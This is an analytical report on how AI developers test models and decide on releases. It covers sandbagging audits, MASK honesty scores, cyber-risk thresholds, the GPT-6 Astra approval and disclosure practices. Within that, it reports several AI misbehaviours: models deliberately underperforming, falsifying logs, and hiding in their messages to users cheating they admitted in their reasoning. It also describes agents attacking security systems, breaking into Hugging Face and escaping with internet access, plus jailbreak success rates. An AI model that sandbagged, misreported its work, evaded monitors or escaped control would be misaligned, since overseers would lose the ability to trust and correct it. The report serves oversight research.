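Sandbagging is difficult to detect even for people who know that some of the models they are testing are doing it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams of researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform under certain conditions. The other team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

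After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, fewer than the two and a half that coin flips would average.

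The study's results on recovering the hidden ability were more encouraging. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter much for a release decision, because a developer that wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

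The contest had only one team of testers, and its models were all based on one Llama model and deliberately trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging that emerges on its own might be easier or harder to find, and that the training remedy might work less well on it.

Models can also falsely confess to sandbagging when asked whether they do it. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 such questions. One Llama model wrongly said yes to three and a smaller Llama model wrongly said yes to six, while three models from other families made no such errors.

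There is some evidence that models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without being specially trained to do so. In one test that OpenAI and Apollo used, o3 learned that a high score would stop its deployment. The rate of sandbagging was 1.7% at the end of o3's capability training and 10.8% in the released model. Apollo later gave Sol a similar incentive to answer wrongly, and Sol's accuracy did not fall. However, in another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol completely misunderstood the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, so its behaviour there is hard to interpret.

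### What the results imply about intent

AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may just keep trying things until something works, as OpenAI suggests of Sol. AISI also thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of Sol's behaviour. In a separate AISI test, Sol was asked for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks. It often called its strategy cheating in its reasoning, then played this down or omitted it in its message to the user. This is deceptive in the ordinary sense, but it falls well short of showing that Sol has a lasting hidden goal. AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, although it warned that Sol sometimes recognised that it was being tested.

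METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result from the next model will therefore be ambiguous too.

Nor does cheating by a model show that its developer concealed anything. OpenAI reported both METR's and AISI's findings in its system card.

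### The records an assessor needs

To detect a model gaming a test, an assessor needs the full transcript of every run, including the successful ones, with the model's actions and its unedited reasoning. AISI found that monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. But the reasoning is sometimes missing, so an assessor also needs the actions.

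Tests of the final model may also miss behavior that appeared in earlier versions. One of the tests by OpenAI and Apollo pushed o3 to falsify a log. At the end of its capability training, the model did so in 95.2% of samples and showed metagaming in 54.9%. In the released version, the rates were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its metagaming. Someone who tested only the released version would not see the drop or know to ask what caused it.

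Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) therefore argues that assessors should test intermediate versions of the model and examine the training data, including transcripts from training and the rewards the model received. These could show whether training had repeatedly rewarded the behaviour. Apollo also wants a log of what the developer did each time it noticed a problem. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until alarming reasoning disappears, it may be teaching the model to hide that reasoning, even if each adjustment was sensible.

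Apollo plans to offer such assessments itself, and it admits it is very uncertain whether a scheming model would be easier to catch during training. But METR, too, says that checking whether models are just getting better at evading monitors requires "deep access to internal systems". For Sol, METR lists the final model and its raw chain of thought among the things OpenAI provided, but no intermediate versions or training data.

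## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

After a model is tested, someone has to decide whether it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or to stay unreleased. A developer can set a fixed score beyond which the model fails, define the dangerous ability and judge whether the evidence fits the definition, or ask people who know the model well.

A fixed number is the easiest of these for an outsider to check. xAI's limit on lying is a good example because readers can follow the rule through the company's model cards, from its first publication to its disappearance.

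### xAI's 50% limit

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made release conditional on "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* describes MASK's public set of more than 1,000 examples in settings where people expect honesty, such as professional communication and the reporting of statistics.

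xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a test for lying. Testers record the model's answer in a scenario that gives it an incentive to lie, then ask it separately, without that pressure, what it believes, and compare the two answers.

For example, the instructions might tell a model that it works for a tobacco company and must protect sales. A customer asks whether smoking causes lung cancer, and the model says no. If the model consistently says yes when asked neutrally, MASK counts the denial as a lie. If its neutral answers vary, MASK doesn't count a lie, because the model has no settled belief to contradict.

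This detail can make a model look more honest if it has fewer consistent beliefs, because xAI divides the number of lies by the number of all questions. Suppose a model lies on 480 of 1,000 questions and has no consistent belief on another 200. Its dishonesty rate is 48%, which is within xAI's limit, but it lied on 60% of the 800 questions where the test could detect a lie.

Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded this limit, scoring 71.9%. xAI excused the result because it had designed the model for coding, yet it wrote in the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that it ran the test because customers could also use the model for general chat. xAI also suggested that its safety training partly caused the high score by teaching the model to answer every request that didn't clearly express a prohibited intent.

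The rule contained no exception for coding models. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit applied regardless of a model's capabilities or use, and asks what reasoning about loss of control would justify exempting coding agents.

xAI did leave itself some room elsewhere in the framework. It said that the expected benefits of a release might conceivably outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example was a model with hacking abilities that it would offer to trusted parties because defenders would gain more than attackers. A coding model for ordinary customers is a very different case, and xAI didn't appeal to this passage in the card. The documents therefore show that xAI released a model that exceeded its published limit. In effect this was a waiver, although xAI didn't call it one. It was not concealment, since xAI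 published both the score and its reason for going ahead.

### From 49% to 0.67%

The table shows the dishonesty rates for this and other Grok models. The figure for Grok 4 Fast comes from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and the rest come from xAI's cards.

| Model | Date | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | MASK | 71.9% |
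| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | "modified version" of MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

Grok 4.1 with reasoning scored 49%, passing by one percentage point. On 1,000 questions, chance alone could move that score by about three points in either direction, so a second run might well have put the model over the limit. xAI also wrote that honesty training reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, although both versions lied more often than Grok 4. The claim could be true if xAI was comparing the model with an earlier stage of its own training, but the card includes no score for that stage.

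xAI kept the rule when it rewrote its framework on 30 December 2025. In that version, xAI (2025) repeated the 50% limit word for word and stated that the document complied with California's new law on frontier AI, SB 53.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 scored 27% on "a modified version of the MASK dataset", compared with 43% for Grok 4, but it doesn't describe the modification. Grok 4 also scored 43% on the original test, so either the modification made no difference to its score or the comparison mixes two tests. Readers can't tell from the card which is true.

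Grok 4.20 also has a mode in which several agents work together. xAI reported no MASK score for this mode because the test replaces standing instructions that the agents need. The explanation was reasonable, but xAI still had no score to compare with its limit for one of the two modes it offered.

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduced MASK-Rectified and explained the change in a footnote. The new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, and knows it, rather than asserting a genuine belief. There is a good case for this. An actor who says "I am the king of Denmark" isn't lying, and a test that punishes a model for following an instruction to play a character is partly a test of obedience.

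Pressure on a model to lie often comes from the role it is given. The tobacco company's assistant, for example, is playing a role, but a customer who asks it about cancer may not know that. The grader must therefore decide which roles are innocent, and xAI doesn't publish the criteria or the number of answers it excluded.

If a model contradicts its beliefs on 270 of 1,000 questions and the grader reclassifies 260 of those answers as role-play, its dishonesty rate falls from 27% to 1% without any change in its behaviour. The drop to 0.67% may reflect better training, more lenient grading or both. Publishing the score under both sets of rules would have shown how much each contributed.

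MASK-Rectified can still show changes between models if xAI applies it consistently. By that measure, the rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6, though it remained low. According to a note in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected the MASK result five days after first publishing the card. The note doesn't give the earlier figure or the reason for the correction.

By then, xAI had dropped the 50% rule. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June doesn't mention MASK and contains no numerical limit for any risk. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without specifying them. According to the framework, the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Two weeks later, in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI called its dishonesty score a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". xAI didn't explain in the framework why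 it had dropped the limit. Grok 4.5 would have passed easily under the new grading, so xAI probably didn't need to drop the limit to release it.

The same change makes xAI's claims about biological weapons harder to check. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI says that the model falls below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. It also reports a score of 67.4% on a virology test on which human experts score about 22%. The risk may still be low, since answering questions isn't the same as making a weapon. But nobody outside xAI can confirm that 67.4% is below the threshold, because the framework doesn't specify the threshold.

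### A number that measured the wrong thing

Losing the MASK rule may not have made anyone less safe. The AI Lab Watch newsletter version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". xAI had adopted the limit to address loss of control, the danger that people become unable to direct or shut down an AI system. But MASK mostly measures whether a model will say false things when pressured to.

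A model could do badly on MASK because it is too obedient, as xAI suggested of Grok Code Fast 1. A model that wanted to escape human control would have good reason to answer questions about tobacco honestly. The result therefore reveals little about the danger, whether the model passes or fails. The limit was also very loose, since it allowed a model to lie in 49% of these situations.

This objection is persuasive, but it applies to xAI's choice of test rather than to fixed numbers in general. The MASK rule was still useful because anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that xAI had set its rule aside, without needing access to the company or arguing about definitions. The June framework offers no comparable check.

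Even a fixed number can leave room for interpretation, as xAI's other limit showed. It allowed models to answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI reported that its filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked directly, and 20% when they used prompt injection to get around it. The model might refuse some of the questions the filter missed, so these figures aren't quite the share it would answer. But the rule didn't specify whether attempts to evade the safeguards counted, and the model's compliance could depend on that.

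### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

Under OpenAI's verbal definition for cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. This definition is much closer to the feared harm than a rate of lying is, but somebody has to decide which targets count as reasonably hardened.

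OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company used this wording to reach a decision in February 2026. OpenAI studied past incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required the attackers to find advanced flaws, run an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and gave each test a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three.

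OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model had reached High, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It didn't regard the test results as proof, partly because its simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice an intruder.

Some of the evidence separating GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was weak. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with a set of attacks on web applications called CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on that test and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 tasks three times each, so the gap amounts to about three of 102 attempts. The two models scored equally on the professional hacking challenges. If the pass mark for consistency lay between 87% and 90%, luck could have decided which model OpenAI treated as dangerous.

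OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity was cautious and drew no serious complaints. The dispute was about the safeguards against a misaligned model, which the Preparedness Framework lists for a High model before large-scale internal use. In the system card, OpenAI said these safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it judged that the model lacked that autonomy.

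*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and called the framework's wording ambiguous. It also said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

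OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm on its own initiative. But a good reason for a condition doesn't show that the rule already included it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That would have been easy, since OpenAI can amend its framework whenever it likes.

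A more serious problem is that OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It couldn't be certain that GPT-5.3-Codex had dangerous hacking abilities, so it assumed the model did. OpenAI said it also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and assumed the model lacked it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards.

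Some evidence also went against OpenAI's position. The Midas Project noted that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. In the system card, OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons" during hacking challenges. OpenAI could still be right, because the autonomy it had in mind may require much more than finishing a hacking challenge. But OpenAI would need to say how much more, and it can't do that precisely without a definitive test.

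The allegation that OpenAI broke its rule remains disputed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early October 2026, there appears to have been no public enforcement action over the release.

### The July dispute about the Critical level

The argument over OpenAI's definitions resumed in July, when some safety experts took the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical level.

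The framework describes two ways a model might reach that level in cybersecurity. It might find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or it might devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The attack closely fits parts of this description, since no person directed the agents against Hugging Face. But the agents breached one company, not "many" critical systems, and because hundreds of them took part, the incident doesn't show what one could do alone. Whether it meets the second description depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and whether the agents' methods were new. Careful readers could accept every fact in OpenAI's technical report and still disagree about whether the attack crossed the threshold.

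OpenAI admitted that it had underestimated the research model, but not that the model was Critical, and its August warning about that level concerned a different model, Astra. Whether the research model was Critical therefore remains unresolved. A real attack is in some ways better evidence than a benchmark, because the target was real and nobody had designed it to be solvable. But the verbal definition of the level was written for planned tests, and it gave OpenAI and its critics little help in classifying an accident.

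### Asking the staff

When tests stop being informative, a developer may have only its employees' judgement to rely on. This happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had crossed the danger threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

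The survey had two advantages. Benchmarks consist of tidy problems with known answers, but researchers also have to decide which problems to work on and notice when a plan has failed, and people who use the model every day see it attempt both. The survey also covered likely improvements over three months, so Anthropic wasn't judging only how the model performed at the time.

However, 16 is a small sample. By the method used earlier for failed hacking attempts, zero out of 16 is compatible with up to about 17% of similar employees answering yes. This assumes that Anthropic chose the 16 at random from a larger group. If it deliberately chose heavy users, their answers may be better informed but less representative of the rest of the staff.

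Agreement among colleagues can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If 16 people each had an independent 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.4¹⁶, or less than one in two million. But these employees use the same model with the same tools and discuss it with each other. If the tools keep a capability from showing, none of them will see it, and 16 answers may be little better evidence than one.

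The respondents also had a stake in the answer, because they worked for the company that would bear the consequences of a yes. Under the policy then in force, those consequences could have been severe. Holden Karnofsky described feeling this pressure when he judged Anthropic's models. It doesn't show that anyone answered dishonestly, but it gives an employee who sincerely finds the question borderline a reason to settle on no.

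A better survey would still draw on the staff's knowledge but reduce these problems. Anthropic could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, since 16 people who each put the chance at 30% would all answer no. It could collect the answers anonymously, include outsiders who have used the model for several weeks, and decide beforehand how many worried respondents would change the outcome. If it questions anyone again after an inconvenient answer, it should publish both answers.

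Anthropic changed the consequences of crossing a threshold. Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, it dropped its pledge to pause and committed to explaining its reasoning in regular risk reports. Dropping the pledge should reduce the pressure to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold, and a written argument is easier to criticise than a count of votes. But Anthropic would also have to do less if it concluded that a model had crossed one.

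### When the company cannot rule it out

When a developer can't determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, it can treat the model as above the threshold until it can show otherwise. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them. Precaution is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected waste:

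p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss 99 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should add them once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. For catastrophic harms, the loss may be far larger, so even a model that is probably harmless should often get the safeguards.

But the company bears most of C, while the public would bear most of L. If the company counts only a tenth of the loss, its break-even probability rises from 1% to about 9%, so it can wait too long even if it reasons carefully and in good faith.

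Treating a model as High as a precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards against hacking obstruct people who are trying to repair software, because searching for a flaw looks much the same whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it. OpenAI acknowledges this conflict and says it is trying to keep these abilities easily available to defenders. A precautionary label is also less informative than a finding. Once a company treats every new model as High, outsiders can no longer tell from the label whether the danger is growing.

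Precaution becomes far more expensive at higher danger levels. When OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had to add safeguards but could still sell the product, whereas treating a model as Critical can mean stopping work on it. The larger C becomes, the more a developer will want to conclude that it can rule the danger out, even though a mistake would do the most harm at these higher levels.

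The phrase "cannot rule out" therefore needs its own standard, because taken literally it applies to almost any model. No finite number of failed attempts proves that a model will never succeed. OpenAI's canary thresholds provide a standard by specifying which results trigger the precaution. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in its biology tests, it also counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide dangerous knowledge. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses eight, OpenAI treats its score as 68.

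In cybersecurity, though, a model must pass all three tests before OpenAI applies the safeguards. If a dangerous model had a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results were independent, it would pass all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so OpenAI would treat it as safe in about one case out of four. Under a more cautious rule, OpenAI would apply the safeguards after two passes and a near miss, or repeat any test that a model narrowly failed.

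A company that adds safeguards as a precaution also needs a way to decide when to remove them. Otherwise it must either keep unnecessary safeguards forever or drop them when they become inconvenient. Before the release, it could name the study that would justify removing them, the result that study would need to show, and someone outside the product team to judge the result. Anthropic's experience with laboratory studies in biology suggests that this process will often be slow.

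## Approving the release and reporting the results

Once a developer has judged a model's abilities and chosen its safeguards, someone has to approve the release. At the leading companies, the people who study the risks most closely usually advise on that decision but don't make it.

### Who can stop a release

| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Can the advisers block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
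| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | the chief executive or a delegate | no |
| Anthropic | internal specialists, and colleagues who criticise their draft | the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | no, though the officer may be able to |
| Google DeepMind | not named | an "appropriate governance function" | unclear |

Google DeepMind no longer names the councils that review its models, so readers can't tell who decides on a release or whether anyone can overrule that decision. At Anthropic, the officer can stop a release if the officer and the chief executive must both agree to it, but the officer works for the company that wants to launch.

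At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a release that the advisory group opposes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends removing that power. The resulting veto would strengthen the group, but less than it might seem, because the same leadership appoints its members.

OpenAI's framework offers a weaker protection. OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, except for some highly sensitive information. If the chief executive overruled the group, the company should therefore have an internal record of it, but the public would learn of it only if OpenAI or an employee disclosed it.

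It is also less clear than before whether the group sees every decision, since OpenAI wrote in November 2026 only that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. The company's legal framework from May is similarly loose. In it, OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a model's risks, informed by the group and by outside experts "as available and appropriate". That phrase might apply only to the experts or also to the group.

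There is also an unresolved dispute about the staff who prepare the evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, and had moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI told ETV Bharat that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Both accounts could describe the same reorganisation.

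### Three early disputes at OpenAI

Before it had the advisory group, OpenAI shared a safety board with Microsoft, its main investor, to review major releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After investigating further, it confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. This doesn't show that anyone meant to evade the board.

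A second dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal account, chief executive Sam Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had decided the model didn't need the board's review. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman that. The allegation concerns private conversations, and an honest misunderstanding could explain it. OpenAI says product safety concerns didn't cause the board to briefly remove Altman that month, but this doesn't settle what he told Murati. A written waiver signed by the lawyer would have prevented the dispute.

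The third dispute is about haste. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had shortened its main safety tests of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the pace made the tests worse, not about the pace itself. Because the launch date was already fixed, anyone who wanted more evidence had to ask for a delay.

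Similar complaints appeared in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then one of its safety leaders, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up routine tests, but it helps less with a strange result, which may need a person to read transcripts or design a new test.

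### How OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI classed as Critical. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The release therefore shows how the approval process works when the company itself says the danger is serious.

When OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out this level for cybersecurity, it paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security controls, while work that already met them continued. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold.

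OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever halted development in the framework's sense. In August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so it could argue that the rule on halting didn't apply. By the time it announced that finding, it also considered the safeguards sufficient, so the public never saw the rule force a halt. OpenAI can fairly reply that it slowed down before the rule required it to. But it described the aims of its safeguards only in general terms, saying for example that they must "robustly prevent" certain attacks, and gave no pass mark that an outsider could check.

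The evidence for the finding itself was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. These flaws were in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new version, and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

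Human experts then directed tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score because a model can't have memorised attacks on previously unknown flaws.

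They fit the definition of Critical less closely. The framework refers to "many" critical systems and attacks "without human intervention", while OpenAI described tests of a few systems and wrote that Astra works "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI seems to have read its definition a little loosely, which made the classification stricter. That was cautious, but OpenAI could also read the definition more narrowly for a later model and classify it less strictly.

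#### The limits on Astra

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Other customers got a version that refused more requests and had more monitoring. On a set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

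That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would be a weak barrier. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors accounts, so the chance of a completed attack should be much lower. OpenAI didn't give a figure for all the layers together in its announcement, though that figure would be more useful.

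OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave on its own initiative. It set traps in the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This may reflect better training, but the result would have been the same if Astra had recognised the traps.

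Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour flags a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. For customers who connect their own software to Astra, the flagged task stops. Asking the user is a sensible check on a model that exceeds its instructions, but it does not protect against a user who wants an attack to succeed. OpenAI therefore needs the separate controls on misuse.

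#### Who checked the decision

In August OpenAI had promised to test Astra with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. In the 1 September announcement it mentioned external red-teaming (attempts by outsiders to defeat the safeguards), but it didn't name the testers, report a separate verdict from any of them, or say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Outsiders had known for almost four weeks that Astra might be Critical, which is more warning than they get before most releases. But the formal finding came only two days before the launch, and the system card came out on launch day. OpenAI's leadership made the final decisions on the classification, the safeguards and the release.

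### Releases that developers held back

OpenAI's process did stop the release of Astra's successor, at least for a while. In late September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

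OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September. It has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

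In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that his company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was responding to calls for the whole industry to slow down, which he implied was unnecessary. The example supported his argument that a company can manage the risk itself, so the details matter, but his statement doesn't establish what Meta's tests found or who asked for the delay.

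These cases are evidence in favour of self-policing. Delaying a major model is expensive, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 although no law or regulator is known to have ordered it to. That decision is evidence against the claim that internal review never affects a release.

The public can't tell from announcements of withheld models how often the review fails. Suppose Larch's reviewers hold back two dangerous models in a year. If Larch built only two that year, the reviewers caught them all, but if it built ten, they missed eight. The public sees the same two announcements in both cases, and may not learn about the eight they missed until something goes wrong.

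OpenAI also made its decisions under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into another company in July, and a second escape in September came just before the news about GPT-6.1. A company may be more careful after an embarrassing accident than a year later, when a rival has a better product. To judge the process, an investigator would need the records of every model that reached final review, including the disagreements and the releases that went ahead.

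### Late and missing reports

Most outsiders learn about a release decision from the system card, if there is one. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing one. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company didn't answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. The public record therefore doesn't show that xAI skipped testing, only that it hadn't published a report. But xAI had committed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclosing what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks.

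Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results warranted more safeguards. People were already using the model, but outsiders could not answer these questions.

By the time xAI published a model card for Grok 4 in August, it had dropped the draft capability thresholds that the model reportedly exceeded in cybersecurity. If xAI had published the results at launch, critics could have asked it to explain the release while its draft still included those thresholds.

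Its card for Grok 4.5 may also have been late. The *Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, a name xAI now also uses, is dated 14 July 2026. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the model launched publicly on 9 July without a card, a day after it became available through the coding tool Cursor. By that account, the card was five days late. But Park's byline is that of a "Forkast mind", which suggests that an AI system wrote the article, so the launch date needs a better source. The card lists Grok 4.5 as already available, which is consistent with Park's account but also with a launch on the card's date.

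If Park is right, customers had the model for five days before they could see some important results. For example, Grok 4.5 with its usual safeguards removed scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws. GPT-5.5 scored 73.7%. Five days is short compared with the wait for Grok 4's card, but an attacker with a capable model could do a lot in that time.

Before a release, a critic who finds a weak test can ask the developer to repeat it, and the developer loses only time. After the release, customers have built products on the model, and withdrawing it would be costly and embarrassing. If the developer has published the model's weights, it can't withdraw them because other people have copies. An objection raised after release is therefore much less likely to change the outcome.

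A card published on launch day also comes too late for people to object before the model is released. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to publish the company's findings with each frontier release, which helps people decide whether to use a model. Publishing a full draft earlier could reveal product plans or point attackers to a weakness. OpenAI's early warning about Astra suggests a compromise. A developer could publish its provisional classification, planned safeguards and main uncertainties a few weeks before launch, and show the sensitive details to a smaller group of reviewers.

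#### Redactions and later changes

OpenAI's framework allows the company to redact or summarise its results "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety", so even a report published on time can omit important evidence. Safety is a good reason to withhold a recipe for a weapon or a working jailbreak. Claims of intellectual property are harder for outsiders to assess, because the company can apply the label to almost anything about how it trained or tested a model. The company should at least mark each omission, give the reason and state whether the missing material affects the conclusion. Someone outside the company should then see the full version.

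Reports also change after publication. The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) includes a dated list of changes, which is much better than OpenAI's unexplained edits to Astra's benchmark scores. On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. On 29 September, it added an appendix about "dots", continuously running agents that use Astra.

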